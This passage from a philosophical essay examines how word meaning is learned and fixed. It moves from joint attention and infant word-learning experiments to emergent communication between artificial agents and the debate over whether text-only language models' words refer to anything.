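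Her solution is joint attention, in which two people focus on the same thing because they are attending to each other. Each attends to the other's attention and understands that it is directed at something. They make what she calls attention contact, usually by meeting each other's eyes, and they look back and forth between each other and the object. Suppose a speaker has seen someone hide something in one of several identical boxes. The box doesn't stand out to the hearer, but she can identify it by following the speaker's gaze. If the speaker glances at a passing dog, the hearer can ignore the glance, because he doesn't look back and forth between the dog and her.

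In Brinck's account, a speaker intends the hearer to attend to an object as a result of attending to the speaker's attention. Each can see where the other is looking, so neither needs beliefs about the other's beliefs. This requires less thinking about other minds than the philosopher Paul Grice's account of meaning, in which a speaker intends to produce a belief in the hearer partly by getting her to recognise that intention.

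Karla's interpreter would then add a column to the notebook for what Karla was attending to when she spoke. As with holding true, an observer can often detect attention before knowing what the speaker thinks. Attention helps the interpreter choose the condition *p*, but it doesn't separate belief from meaning. When the man says "Lo, a rabbit", he and his companion may both be staring at the hedgehog, but the companion can't tell from this whether the man has made a mistake. Brinck accepts that the evidence from joint attention is inconclusive and that speakers must still agree on how to classify what they see. She claims only that joint attention gives interpretation a place to start, and allows that there may be others. Eye contact, at least, seems dispensable, since she notes that people born blind eventually seem to compensate for its absence, though they are often delayed in understanding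 other minds.

### Following a speaker's attention

An infant who linked each new word to whatever she was looking at would often be wrong. The psychologist Dare Baldwin (1991), in *Infants' contribution to the achievement of joint reference*, tested whether infants make this mistake. She taught 64 infants aged 16 to 19 months new names for new toys. In one condition, the experimenter looked at and named the toy the infant was looking at. In the other, the experimenter looked at and named a different toy.

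The infants learned the names in the first condition. In the second, they showed no tendency to attach the name to the toy they had been looking at. This is good evidence that infants of this age take a speaker's gaze into account, but weaker evidence that they worked out which toy the speaker meant, because an infant who was merely confused by the mismatch would also avoid the error.

Brinck's requirement of attention contact is harder to support as a condition on learning words. In *Learning Words through Overhearing* (2001), Akhtar, Jipson and Callanan compared two-year-olds who were spoken to directly with others who only watched. An experimenter hid four unfamiliar toys in buckets and said things like "Let's find the toma" before taking out one of them. The child heard "toma" nine times, always before the toy came into view, so the child couldn't simply link the word to what was visible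 at the time. In the overhearing condition, the experimenter spoke to another adult and made no eye contact with the child. Afterwards the experimenter asked the child to pick out the toma from the four toys. The researchers taught a made-up verb, "meek", in a similar way, using an action that could be done to a toy character.

| Age and type of word | Correct when addressed | Correct when overhearing |
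|---|---|---|
| About 2½, object name | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| About 2½, verb | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| About 2, object name | 12 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| About 2, verb | 8 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| About 2, verb, overhearers play with the props first | 8 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

A child who guessed would be right a quarter of the time. The results for object names are clearly better, and few children picked the same toy when the experimenter asked for their favourite. The younger children's results for verbs are less clear. Akhtar and colleagues count 7 correct out of 16 as above chance, but guessing would produce 7 or more about 8% of the time. A stricter analysis, which gave no credit to children who also chose the action as their favourite, found no clear learning of verbs at this age in either condition.

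Gampe, Liebal and Tomasello's *Eighteen-month-olds learn novel words through overhearing* (2012) extended the finding to younger children, who had not interacted with the adult before she used the new word. Adults rarely speak directly to infants in some communities, including an Inuit community in northern Quebec and a Mayan town in Chiapas, and researchers commonly assume that children there learn much of their language by overhearing.

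Some words are easier to learn by overhearing a conversation than by taking part in it. A child who hears "you" only when someone is speaking to her could reasonably conclude that it is her name. She can correct this mistake by hearing other people call each other "you". Akhtar and colleagues cite evidence that second-born children, who overhear more talk between a parent and an older sibling, use pronouns correctly more often than first-born children.

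An overhearing child still has to work out what the speaker is attending to, as Akhtar and colleagues point out, but the speaker doesn't have to attend to her. She learns from a triangle formed by two other people. This counts against the idea that a learner must be part of the triangle for each word she learns. But these children already talked, so it is little evidence about whether a child could learn her first words that way. Joint attention also clearly helps. Akhtar and colleagues report that children learn names best when adults name what the children are already looking at, and that in a later study by Baldwin and others, toddlers resisted learning a word when they couldn't establish joint attention with the speaker.

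### Counting across scenes

A learner may also be able to find out what a word goes with by keeping track of what is present whenever she hears it. Suppose she hears "ball" and "bat" while seeing a ball and a bat. Later she hears "ball" and "dog" while seeing a ball and a dog. Neither scene shows which word goes with which object, but the counts over both are informative:

| | Ball in view | Bat in view | Dog in view |
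|---|---|---|---|
| Hears "ball" | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Hears "bat" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hears "dog" | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best match for "ball" is the ball. "Bat" and "dog" remain ambiguous unless the learner sees more scenes or assumes that different words name different things.

In *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics*, Smith and Yu (2008) tested 55 infants aged 12 or 14 months. Each infant sat on their mother's lap and watched 30 slides, each showing two brightly coloured shapes while a recorded voice said two made-up words. There were six words and six shapes. Each word occurred ten times, always with its own shape and on average twice with each of the others. The mothers kept their eyes shut so that they couldn't influence the infants. After less than four minutes of training, the infants heard one word at a time and saw two shapes. They looked longer at the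 right shape overall, and reliably so for four of the six words in each age group. On average, 46 of the 55 infants looked longer at the right shape.

No one in the room drew the infants' attention to the right shape, but the experimenters had arranged for words and shapes to occur together. Outside the laboratory, words occur together with things because speakers use the words to talk about them. Smith and Yu also leave open whether the infants learned that a word refers to a shape or merely associated the two more strongly than other pairs.

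Counting can distinguish between candidates only if they sometimes occur apart. Each shape in the experiment had its own colour, so an infant who associated "kaki" with a colour would have done just as well as one who associated it with a shape. The slides also showed separate objects on a white background, which ordinary scenes rarely do. *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* (2025) points out that infants may attend to a large, central object even when a speaker is naming something else, and then need evidence from other scenes to correct the mistake.

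### Learning from one child's recordings

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, tested how much could be learned this way from a child's actual experience. One child wore a camera on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers took about 600,000 frames from 61 hours of video, paired them with 37,500 transcribed utterances, and trained a neural network on these pairs, with no labels from outside the recordings.

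The model turns each frame into a list of numbers, or vector, **v**, and each utterance into a vector **u**. During training, it gets a batch of frames and utterances and has to match them up. The probability it gives to the right utterance for frame *i* is

> exp(**v**ᵢ·**u**ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(**v**ᵢ·**u**ⱼ / τ),

where the dot product **v**·**u** is larger when two vectors are more alike, the sum runs over all the utterances in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the model prefers the best match. Training adjusts the network to raise this probability, and the corresponding one for matching a frame to an utterance. If "ball" often accompanies frames with balls in them, their vectors move closer together.

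Vong and colleagues tested the model by giving it a word and four frames from the child's recordings. It chose the right frame 61.6% of the time across 22 categories, where guessing would give 25%. The same network trained on randomly shuffled pairs of words and scenes scored 26.7%, so the original model had learned from how they were paired. On pictures of isolated objects, which looked very different from the recordings, it scored only 34.7% across 64 categories. Vong and colleagues estimate that a directly labelled example was worth at least seven natural utterances.

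The model learned without interacting with anyone, but its data came from a child who was interacting with his parents. When he turned towards something they mentioned, the camera turned with him, and it also recorded them talking about what he was looking at. The experiment shows that a learner can acquire some word meanings without taking part in a triangle, but not that the same recordings would have been available without one. Shuffling the pairs doesn't test this, because it destroys every link between words and scenes, whether or not interaction produced it.

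Later work suggests that the quality of these links matters a great deal. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) automatically transcribed over 500 hours of recordings from three children and trained a separate model on each child's data. On a harder test with 41 categories, the best models scored 51%, 49% and 43%. After watching some of the videos, they suggested that the third child's model did worse because his parents often discussed things unrelated to what he could see. More data of the same kind helped little, as accuracy on the original test was 63.2% with about three and a half times as much data from the first child.

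Most of what children hear may be of little use for this sort of learning. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, analysed 325 hours of recordings from 19 children. They used a network trained on captioned images from the web to score how well each utterance matched what was in view, and checked that people also found the high-scoring pairs easier to match. On average, only about 13% of adult utterances matched closely. In one that did not, an adult told a child about the cows they would see when they went back to Ohio. The figure is rough, because the scores were based only on the centre of each frame and left out anything that came into view just before or after an utterance.

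The timing of speech may matter more to people than to these models. Trueswell and colleagues (2016) found that shifting the timing by one or two seconds made it harder for participants to identify words from the scenes in which parents had used them. Vong and Lake attribute their models' tolerance of imprecise timing to how slowly a child's view changes. People may be using brief cues, such as a glance just before a word, that a network trained on randomly sampled still frames can't use.

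Recent models have addressed other limitations. Vong and Lake's model could train on the same data up to 100 times, which no child can do. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) describes a model that learned links between words and objects from a single pass through the recordings in their original order. In *Objects Before Words* (2026), Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues gave a model a bias towards treating scenes as collections of objects, because the thing a parent names is often absent from the frame or lost in clutter. This raised accuracy on a 15-category test by 2.6 percentage points over the original model.

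Some of this progress relies on help that children don't get. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) reports filtering children's recordings with a separate network that could already match words to scenes, discarding clips in which the words and the video didn't match well. Together with filters for short clips and poor transcripts, this left 138 of 478 hours.

### Talking Heads

At the end of the 1990s, the Belgian AI researcher Luc Steels ran the Talking Heads experiment, in which software agents had to create their own words by interacting. The agents took turns controlling a pair of movable cameras pointed at a whiteboard with coloured shapes on it. One agent, the speaker, chose a shape and looked for a feature that distinguished it from the others in view, such as its colour, size or position. It then produced its word for that feature, inventing one if necessary. The other agent guessed which shape the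 speaker meant. If the guess was wrong, the speaker indicated the right shape, and both agents adjusted how strongly they linked the word to various features. Over many rounds, the agents developed a largely shared vocabulary.

This is close to a working model of primitive triangulation, and the aspect problem arises in it. Suppose the only red shape on the board is also the leftmost. The speaker uses its word for red, and the hearer takes the word to mean "left" and picks the correct shape. The agents succeed even though they have linked the word to different features. They discover this only when a red shape appears on the right, much as Friday needed a lemon to find out that "banana" wasn't a word for yellow things.

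The agents could resolve this because Steels had given them all the same way of dividing the image into shapes and the same few features to measure. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) describes a similar study in which simulated agents developed colour categories and names for them by playing games with colour samples. There too, the researchers had limited what a word could be about. Ludwig's objection about similarity applies to both studies because the interaction selected among candidate meanings that people had already chosen.

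### Agents that can communicate about noise

Later researchers gave agents photographs and let them learn what to pay attention to. In the game from Lazaridou and colleagues' *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016), two neural networks see the same pair of pictures, for example a beaver and a bayonet. The sender is told which one is the target and sends a single symbol. The receiver sees the pictures in random order and has to choose the target, and both get a reward if it succeeds. Since the agents might be relying on details of particular pictures, the researchers also showed the sender and receiver different pictures of the same kinds of thing. If the target was a dog, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. The agents could still coordinate, which suggested that their symbols stood for kinds such as dogs.

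In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated both games with pictures from 463 categories. For every pair of pictures, they measured how similar an agent's internal representations of the two were. They then correlated these similarities between the two agents, and between each agent and the image data it had received. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement about which pictures were more alike.

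After successful training on the same pictures, the two agents' similarity scores had a correlation of 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with those in the image data. The agents had come to agree with each other but had moved away from the categories that people would use. Two pictures of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the image data but −0.27 for the sender. The similarity between pictures of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

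Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the pictures with random noise. Guessing would give 50% in each of these tests:

| Training | Same pictures | Different pictures | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The agents could communicate successfully about inputs that contained no objects. A rule such as "send this symbol if the target has more of some quantity than the other picture" would work for pictures of noise as well as pictures of beavers, and the symbol would not stand for either. Two agents can therefore respond to a shared input and to each other, and succeed nearly every time, without their symbols being about the objects a person sees in that input.

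Bouchacourt and Baroni draw a stronger conclusion, that the agents had extracted no information about kinds of objects, but the middle column of the table makes this doubtful. When the agents see different pictures of a beaver, they have to rely on something the pictures have in common, and they still succeed up to 83% of the time. Bouchacourt and Baroni also found that swapping the target in a pair of noise inputs changed the sender's preferred symbol more than 99% of the time, and took this to suggest that the sender was comparing the two inputs. But any successful sender has to change its symbol when the target changes, even one with words for "beaver" and "bayonet". A better test would keep the target and change the other picture. A sender with a word for beavers could keep using it, while one that was comparing pictures would often have to switch.

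Davidson could accept these results, since he never thought that primitive triangulation was enough for meaning. But they count against the idea that a second creature is enough to make a response about an ordinary object. Both agents respond to the same pair of pictures, but the game rewards them for telling the pictures apart, and they can use any difference that both can detect.

*The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024) notes that later studies routinely use noise to check what agents have learned. A pair of agents that succeeds with pictures but fails with noise must be relying on something in the pictures that noise lacks, though this could be a texture or a colour rather than an animal. The paper also reports that its agents could tell ordinary photographs apart but struggled with Winoground, a set of picture pairs whose captions contain the same words in a different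 order. To tell these pictures apart by what they depict, the agents would have to represent how the things in them are related, which their training did little to encourage.

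## What a model can learn from text alone

The agents in these games at least received pictures. A text-only model, a language model trained only on written words, learns about cows entirely from sentences that people wrote about them. Most of the debate is about whether the word "cow" means anything when such a model produces it. Settling that would leave open whether the model can tell when an author was wrong about cows and when the author was using the word differently.

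### Davidson on Turing's test

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a woman and a computer, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is the woman. Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30% chance of fooling an average interrogator after five minutes of questioning. In "Turing's Test" (1990), which appears in his *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Davidson leaves out the woman and asks only whether an interrogator could tell from the typed answers that the machine thinks.

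Davidson accepts that good answers are evidence of thought. If they are grammatical, fit the questions and show knowledge of the world, somebody's knowledge of English must be responsible for them, but that somebody could be the programmer. A programmer who knows what the words refer to could give the machine only rules for connecting words with other words. The answers would then mean something, though the machine would mean nothing by them. Davidson thinks the test lets the interrogator see too little of the machine's outward behaviour, but he doesn't object to relying on outward behaviour alone.

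He would therefore bring the machine into the open, where the interrogator can watch how its answers depend on things they both perceive. The interrogator could check, for example, whether the machine stops saying "That's a dog" when the dog leaves. This is triangulation between a person and a machine, and it requires a machine whose body can detect many of the things people detect.

Even this would not be enough for Davidson, who also requires a suitable history. He imagines creatures called cogs, which look exactly like dogs but aren't dogs. A man who learned the word "dog" from cogs, and has never met a dog, now sees one and says "That's a dog." He is wrong because his word applies to cogs, but someone who knew only how he responds now could not discover this. A computer with a camera and the right program might also say "That's a dog" at the right moments without ever having encountered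 dogs. Davidson concludes that it can't mean *dog* by the word, and that there is no reason to think it means anything at all.

Davidson saw no reason in principle why a computer could not think, but he held that it would need a great many beliefs to have any at all. A computer that prints the departure time of a flight from Turin to London doesn't know when the flight leaves if it has no idea what a flight is or where Turin is. Language models store far more of this background information than any computer Davidson knew, so the requirement of a suitable history now looks harder to meet than the requirement of many beliefs.

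Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, agrees with Davidson that passing the Turing test doesn't make a machine a thinker, but he thinks Davidson's argument fails to show this. Someone with no causal connection to Socrates or to water may be unable to think about them, but it doesn't follow that she can't think. Kuczynski imagines a brain in a vat that can dream of a four-legged creature running about. He argues that it has the concept of a leg because having that concept means knowing what legs do. It could also be as good at mathematics as a person with the same brain. On his view, a lack of causal connections deprives a thinker of certain concepts, and if Turing's machine can't think at all, there must be some other reason.

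Davidson would not accept this example, since he denied that Swampman, who also lacks the right history, has any thoughts. But the objection is right that the argument from cogs has a gap. The man who grew up with cogs means something by "dog", though not what we mean. His case shows that history affects what a word means, but it doesn't show that a word without such a history means nothing.

Kuczynski's examples help a text-only model less than they may seem to. We naturally credit the brain in the vat with intelligence because it is just like brains that we know can think. A model that has learned what legs do has learned it from sentences about walking and standing, and the words in those sentences raise the same question as "leg".

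### The octopus and the farm

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable, and a very clever octopus taps it. The octopus has never seen life on land, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one islander. Its small talk is convincing. Then the other islander writes that a bear is after her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

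Bender and Koller concluded that text can't teach a system how words relate to things, and that a system without this knowledge will eventually make mistakes that reveal the gap. The second conclusion has held up poorly for models trained on large libraries. People have written a great deal about bears and sticks, which Bender and Koller used as their example, and current models give sensible advice about both. But the first conclusion doesn't depend on how well a system performs.

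The claim has a simple argument behind it, which the American philosopher Hilary Putnam made famous. One can systematically reassign what the words of a language refer to without changing which sentences are true. Suppose a farm has three animals: a dog called Rex, a cat called Tibbs and a mouse called Pip. Only the dog barks, and the only chasing is by the cat, after the mouse. Now shift every name by one animal, so that "Rex" refers to the cat, "Tibbs" to the mouse and "Pip" to the dog. If π(*x*) is the animal that takes the place of *x*, the other words change by this rule:

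A word that was true of *x* is now true of π(*x*), and a word that held between *x* and *y* now holds between π(*x*) and π(*y*).

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| "Rex" | the dog | the cat |
| "Tibbs" | the cat | the mouse |
| "Pip" | the mouse | the dog |
| "barks" | true of the dog | true of the cat |
| "chases" | holds between the cat and the mouse | holds between the mouse and the dog |

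Suppose a farm has a dog named Rex, a cat named Tibbs and a mouse named Pip, and we reinterpret "Rex" as naming the cat, "Tibbs" the mouse and "Pip" the dog. We also reinterpret "barks" as true of the cat instead of the dog, so "Rex barks" is still true. "Chases" now holds between the mouse and the dog, in that order, so "Tibbs chases Pip" is still true, and "Pip chases Tibbs" is still false. "Something barks" remains true and "Everything barks" remains false, because exactly one animal satisfies "barks" on each interpretation. Truthful authors would write the same text about the farm on either interpretation, so we can't tell from the text which one is theirs.

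As with Montminy's "banana", even a visitor to the farm couldn't rule out this interpretation, because "Rex barks" is still true exactly when the dog barks. But text also leaves open interpretations that a visitor could rule out. Suppose an office in another country contains a fire alarm, a battery and a lamp. Let "Rex" refer to the alarm, "Tibbs" to the battery and "Pip" to the lamp, and let "barks" mean *is ringing* and "chases" mean *powers*. While the alarm rings and the battery powers only the lamp, everything in the text is true of the office. When the dog falls silent, people on the farm stop saying "Rex barks", even if the alarm is still ringing, so the visitor can see that they were talking about the dog. A reader who has only the text sees that the sentence has stopped appearing, but can't tell whether a dog stopped barking or an alarm stopped ringing.

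### What relations between sentences reveal

Text may still reveal a great deal about how sentences relate to each other. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a learner could find out from assertions that two expressions have the same value, which programmers write to check their code. A learner that often sees "x = 3" followed by an assertion that x equals 3 could work out what the first line does. Their imaginary learner has more information than any real text contains, because it can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any context and always get the right answer.

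The learner succeeds if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in ordinary arithmetic. It lists all possible strings in a fixed order. Given an expression such as "2+2", it goes through the list until it finds the first string with the same value and represents the expression by that string's position. Two expressions get the same position exactly when they have the same value. The learner can therefore treat "2+2" and "4" as equal without any information about what either stands for. Merrill and colleagues grant that no system without access to the world could identify the real objects that words refer to.

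The learner can fail if values depend on context. The proof uses a family of small programming languages that differ only in a hidden number *m*, which may be infinite. One expression in each program checks whether a given number *n* is less than *m*, and the learner has to work out when this expression has the same value as "True". Suppose it tries every *n* up to 1,000 and the values always match. Then *m* could be infinite, or it could be 1,001, in which case the values stop matching when *n* reaches 1,001. However many numbers the learner tries, it can't tell an infinite *m* from a finite one larger than all of them.

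This result is less specific to text than the paper's title suggests, because a learner that could run the programs and see the results would also have to stop after finitely many runs and would face the same two possibilities. Merrill and colleagues also note that the problem is easy if *n* has an upper limit. If that limit were a million, the learner could find *m* in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range.

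Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, got a more optimistic result by making assumptions about why people write what they write. One sentence entails another if the other must be true whenever the first is. They begin with an artificially simple speaker, who picks at random from the sentences she believes. For speakers like this, *x* entails *y* exactly when

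> p(*xy*) = p(*xx*),

where p(*xy*) is the probability that a text begins with *x* followed by *y*.

For example, suppose authors write only about John's cats. A third of them believe he has none, a third believe he has one, and a third believe he has two. The language has three sentences: "He has none", "He has at least one" and "He has at least two". Authors who believe he has two cats can choose between two sentences, while the others have only one.

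| Text | Probability |
|---|---|
| "At least two", then "at least one" | 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12 |
| "At least two", twice | 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12 |
| "At least one", then "at least two" | 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12 |
| "At least one", twice | 1/3 + (1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2) = 5/12 |

The top two probabilities are equal, so "at least two" entails "at least one". The bottom two differ, so the entailment doesn't hold in reverse. Someone could learn this by counting, without knowing what a cat is or how many John has.

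Real speakers try to be informative and brief. For speakers who do this perfectly, Merrill and colleagues prove that *x* entails *y* exactly when

> p(*xy*) / p(*x*, then stop) = p(*yy*) / p(*y*, then stop).

One test of whether a sentence *x* entails a sentence *y* is whether adding *y* after *x* is as redundant as saying *y* twice. By one estimate, running this test by counting sentences in real text would take about 10¹⁰ sentences of text for four-word sentences, roughly what the language model GPT-3 was trained on in 2020, and ten million times as much for ten-word sentences. A language model could estimate the probabilities of sentences too rare to count. But people hardly ever write the same sentence twice in a row, so training gives a model little basis for estimating p(*yy*), the probability of *y* followed by itself.

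In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried a similar test on real language models. The test detected entailment well above chance across many datasets, but in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. They concluded that the theory had not properly accounted for how much people repeat themselves. The models do pick up information about entailment, but a researcher who relied on the theory would have read it backwards. Merrill and colleagues could detect the reversal because their datasets already recorded which sentences entail which.

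These methods serve much the same purpose as Davidson's principle of coherence, which let an interpreter identify Karla's word for "and" from the sentences she accepted together. They reveal logical relations between sentences, but not what the words refer to. In the farm example, the shift doesn't change which sentences entail which.

### Whether a model can inherit reference

A model's words might refer to things even if the model can't identify those things. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue for this possibility with the example of Luke, a student whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a sentence he has read, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved this. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. Luke's belief fits Gödel, so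 it can't connect the name to Peano. The name's history connects them, leading from Luke through other speakers back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would refer to nobody, because it would have no such history.

A language model trains on words that people have used to refer to things, so the words it produces share that history. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that this history may be enough for those words to refer. It would then determine which of the many interpretations left open by the text is the right one, without the model having to know which. They don't claim to have proved this, and they think it depends on whether a model belongs to a community of speakers. They find the usual arguments that it doesn't belong unconvincing. They also leave open whether the model itself, as opposed to its words, refers to anything.

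Luke's case is easier than the model's, because he borrows one name and learned many other words from things around him. Davidson made the same allowance for someone who has only read about guanacos. A text-only model would have to borrow every word it uses. Mandelkern and Linzen's examples show that any one word can get its reference by borrowing, but not that all of a speaker's words could do so at once. Still, if a word's history gives it its reference, it isn't obvious why the number of borrowed words should matter.

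Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept that a speaker can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, but they think she needs intentions that a model can't have. In their example, Sita mistakes a baseball bat stuck in a window for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and naturally takes her to mean the baseball bat, but what she said is false because she meant the animal. Borrowing a name also takes an intention. The philosopher Saul Kripke pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't using it to refer to the emperor.

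The intentions needn't be conscious, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model lacks even implicit ones. One of their reasons is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about animals or sport. This is true only of the model's initial vector for the word. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that language models represent words differently depending on context, so "bat" can end up with different vectors in a text about caves and a text about baseball.

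Hattiangadi and Schoubye have another, better argument. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings, and which has produced exactly the same texts. A model trained on those texts would plausibly have learned the same weights and given the same answers, so they conclude that its outputs aren't sensitive to what the words mean. Mandelkern and Linzen could reply that facts outside the model fix what its words refer to, so the model needn't differ internally. But the example does show how a text-only model differs from a child. A child in that community would have encountered different things along with the words, and would have learned something different.

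Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that people can learn so much from a model's outputs, even if the outputs are meaningless, because readers supply an "ersatz meaning" by treating the words as if a competent speaker had produced them. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence containing the word "bats", readers assume the word means the animal because no other meaning would be relevant. This explanation works only if the outputs are usually true when people read them as English. So for someone who just wants information, it may not matter much whether the meaning is ersatz.

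### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether states inside a model can be about the world. They start from Stevan Harnad's 1990 puzzle of whether a system that knows no language could learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more words. Language models compute with vectors instead of symbols, but a text-only model's vectors also come only from words. They call this the vector grounding problem. They distinguish five meanings of grounding, including links between words and connections with sensory states inside a system. They argue that the relevant one here is a connection between an internal state and something in the world.

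Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (published in 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023) criticises Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument, which it sets out as two conditions from teleosemantics. A state must carry information about some feature of the world through a causal chain, and a selection process must have favoured the state for carrying that information. Text about fire carries information about fire because people who had encountered fires wrote it. The selection comes partly from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Raters prefer true answers, so this training should favour states that track facts as well as wording. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that learning to predict text can supply the right kind of selection.

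Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that grounding requires neither images nor a body, since a text-only model can meet both of their conditions for it. Images aren't sufficient either. A model can learn to give a picture and its caption similar vectors, but this by itself only connects two of the model's internal states. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that any of these models understands language or knows what it means.

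Cojocariu objects that teleosemantics became credible through its account of animals. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so the world that its states represent also selects those states. In a language model, people's judgments about sentences select the states. The raters have encountered things like fire, but only their scores enter the training, so he concludes that the model derives its connection with the world from them.

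The distance problem makes this objection more precise. A state that correlates with fire also correlates with texts about fire, and a model that learns to predict those texts does well if it matches them, even where they are wrong. Raters would also reward an answer that repeated a false belief they all held. In the toad's case, one could say that its state represents the worm rather than the retinal image because only the worm is nourishing. A similar reason for choosing fire over reports of fire is harder to find. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that ratings improve the model because raters are mostly right about fire. That answer applies Davidson's principle of correspondence to the raters rather than to the model.

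Cojocariu also imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. They soon adapt their use of words like "outside" to a place where nobody can breathe the air. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text from Mars. He takes this to show that its states track text about a world, not the world itself. But the advice is bad only if the model's "outside" means *outside*, so the example seems to assume that the model's words are about something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply that the advice is bad only on the meaning readers give it. Either way, the model can't detect the change on its own, while the settlers notice it at once.

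### What probes recover

Researchers can check what a model has learned about the world by training a probe, a small model that reads some quantity off a language model's internal vectors. To test for geography, they might collect the vector **v** that a model computes for each of many city names, and use some of the cities to find weights **a** and a constant *b* such that

> longitude ≈ **a**·**v** + *b*.

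Researchers do the same for latitude. If the formulas are also accurate for cities that the researchers didn't use to fit them, the vectors carry information about where cities are.

Even Cojocariu, who denies that these models are grounded, accepts that researchers using probes have found vectors that track spatial relations and properties of colours. He also cites Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, which developed internal representations of the board. In his 2026 paper, he compares how models represent different uses of a word and finds that sentences about a particular encounter, such as "the dog jumped onto the couch", have vectors that cluster more tightly than those of general statements, such as "dogs are social animals". He reports this pattern for several categories of word and several models, and attributes it to people writing differently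 about things in front of them.

So a text-only model can learn much more than which words tend to occur together, but this doesn't answer the argument from reassignment. One could reassign "east", "west" and the rest of the language to fit a mirror image of the Earth, on which every longitude has the opposite sign. A probe for the mirrored longitudes would work exactly as well as the original, since it only needs −**a** and −*b* in place of **a** and *b*. The researchers supplied the real longitudes when they trained the probe, so its success doesn't show that the model could distinguish the real map from its mirror image.

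If the cities' positions were shuffled at random, the probe would probably fail on new cities, because no simple formula would convert the vectors into the shuffled positions. This is a reason to prefer the real map to a shuffled one only if we count ordinary distance as more natural than its shuffled counterpart. Ludwig raised the same problem about similarity for an observer of two creatures, and here too people supply the standard. Cojocariu aptly compares a language model to a map drawn from other maps by someone who has never visited the terrain, though such a map still represents that terrain.

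### Mistakes and unusual uses of words

A model could distinguish mistakes from unusual uses of words by the people who wrote its training text even if its own words meant nothing, much as a program can sort phone calls without understanding them. Inheriting reference would not help it do this. For example, Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano, but Luke hasn't noticed that the sentence he read is false.

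Other passages can help a model work out what an author means, as with the old book that called the whale a fish. Authors define their terms and correct one another, and many may have written independently about the same thing. But the model has to interpret those passages too. An author who writes that whales breathe through gills is wrong about whales, unless the author also uses "gills" in an unusual way.

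Merrill and colleagues' proof about simple speakers shows how much depends on authors disagreeing. What an author believes appears in it as a latent variable, a quantity that the data never show directly. The speakers are truthful only in the sense that they say what they believe, so the proof still works if most of them are wrong. But it requires that some authors hold each possible set of beliefs. Let *x* be "Moby is a whale" and *y* be "Moby is a fish". Then

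> p(*xx*) − p(*xy*) = Σ p(*w*) / *n*(*w*)²,

where the sum runs over every set of beliefs *w* on which Moby is a whale but not a fish, p(*w*) is the share of authors with those beliefs, and *n*(*w*) is the number of sentences they hold true. If no author has such beliefs, the difference is zero, and by this test "Moby is a whale" entails "Moby is a fish". A mistake that every author shares therefore looks the same as a definition.

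The proof also assumes that all authors speak the same language. Suppose one author in a hundred writes that Moby is a whale and never that Moby is a fish. The proof must treat her as having a different belief from the others, but she might agree with them about whales and use "fish" more narrowly. Davidson held belief fixed to solve for meaning, while Merrill and colleagues hold meaning fixed and let beliefs vary across authors. Either assumption avoids the circularity of inferring belief and meaning from each other, but a text-only model can't check either one by observing whales.

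## What images and sensor readings add

A text about Rex can fit a dog on a farm and a fire alarm in an office equally well, but photographs would usually settle which it describes. If sentences about Rex keep appearing with pictures of a dog and never with pictures of an alarm, a learner has good reason to reject the reading in which Rex is an alarm. Multimodal models get this kind of evidence because they train on words together with images, sound or other sensor data.

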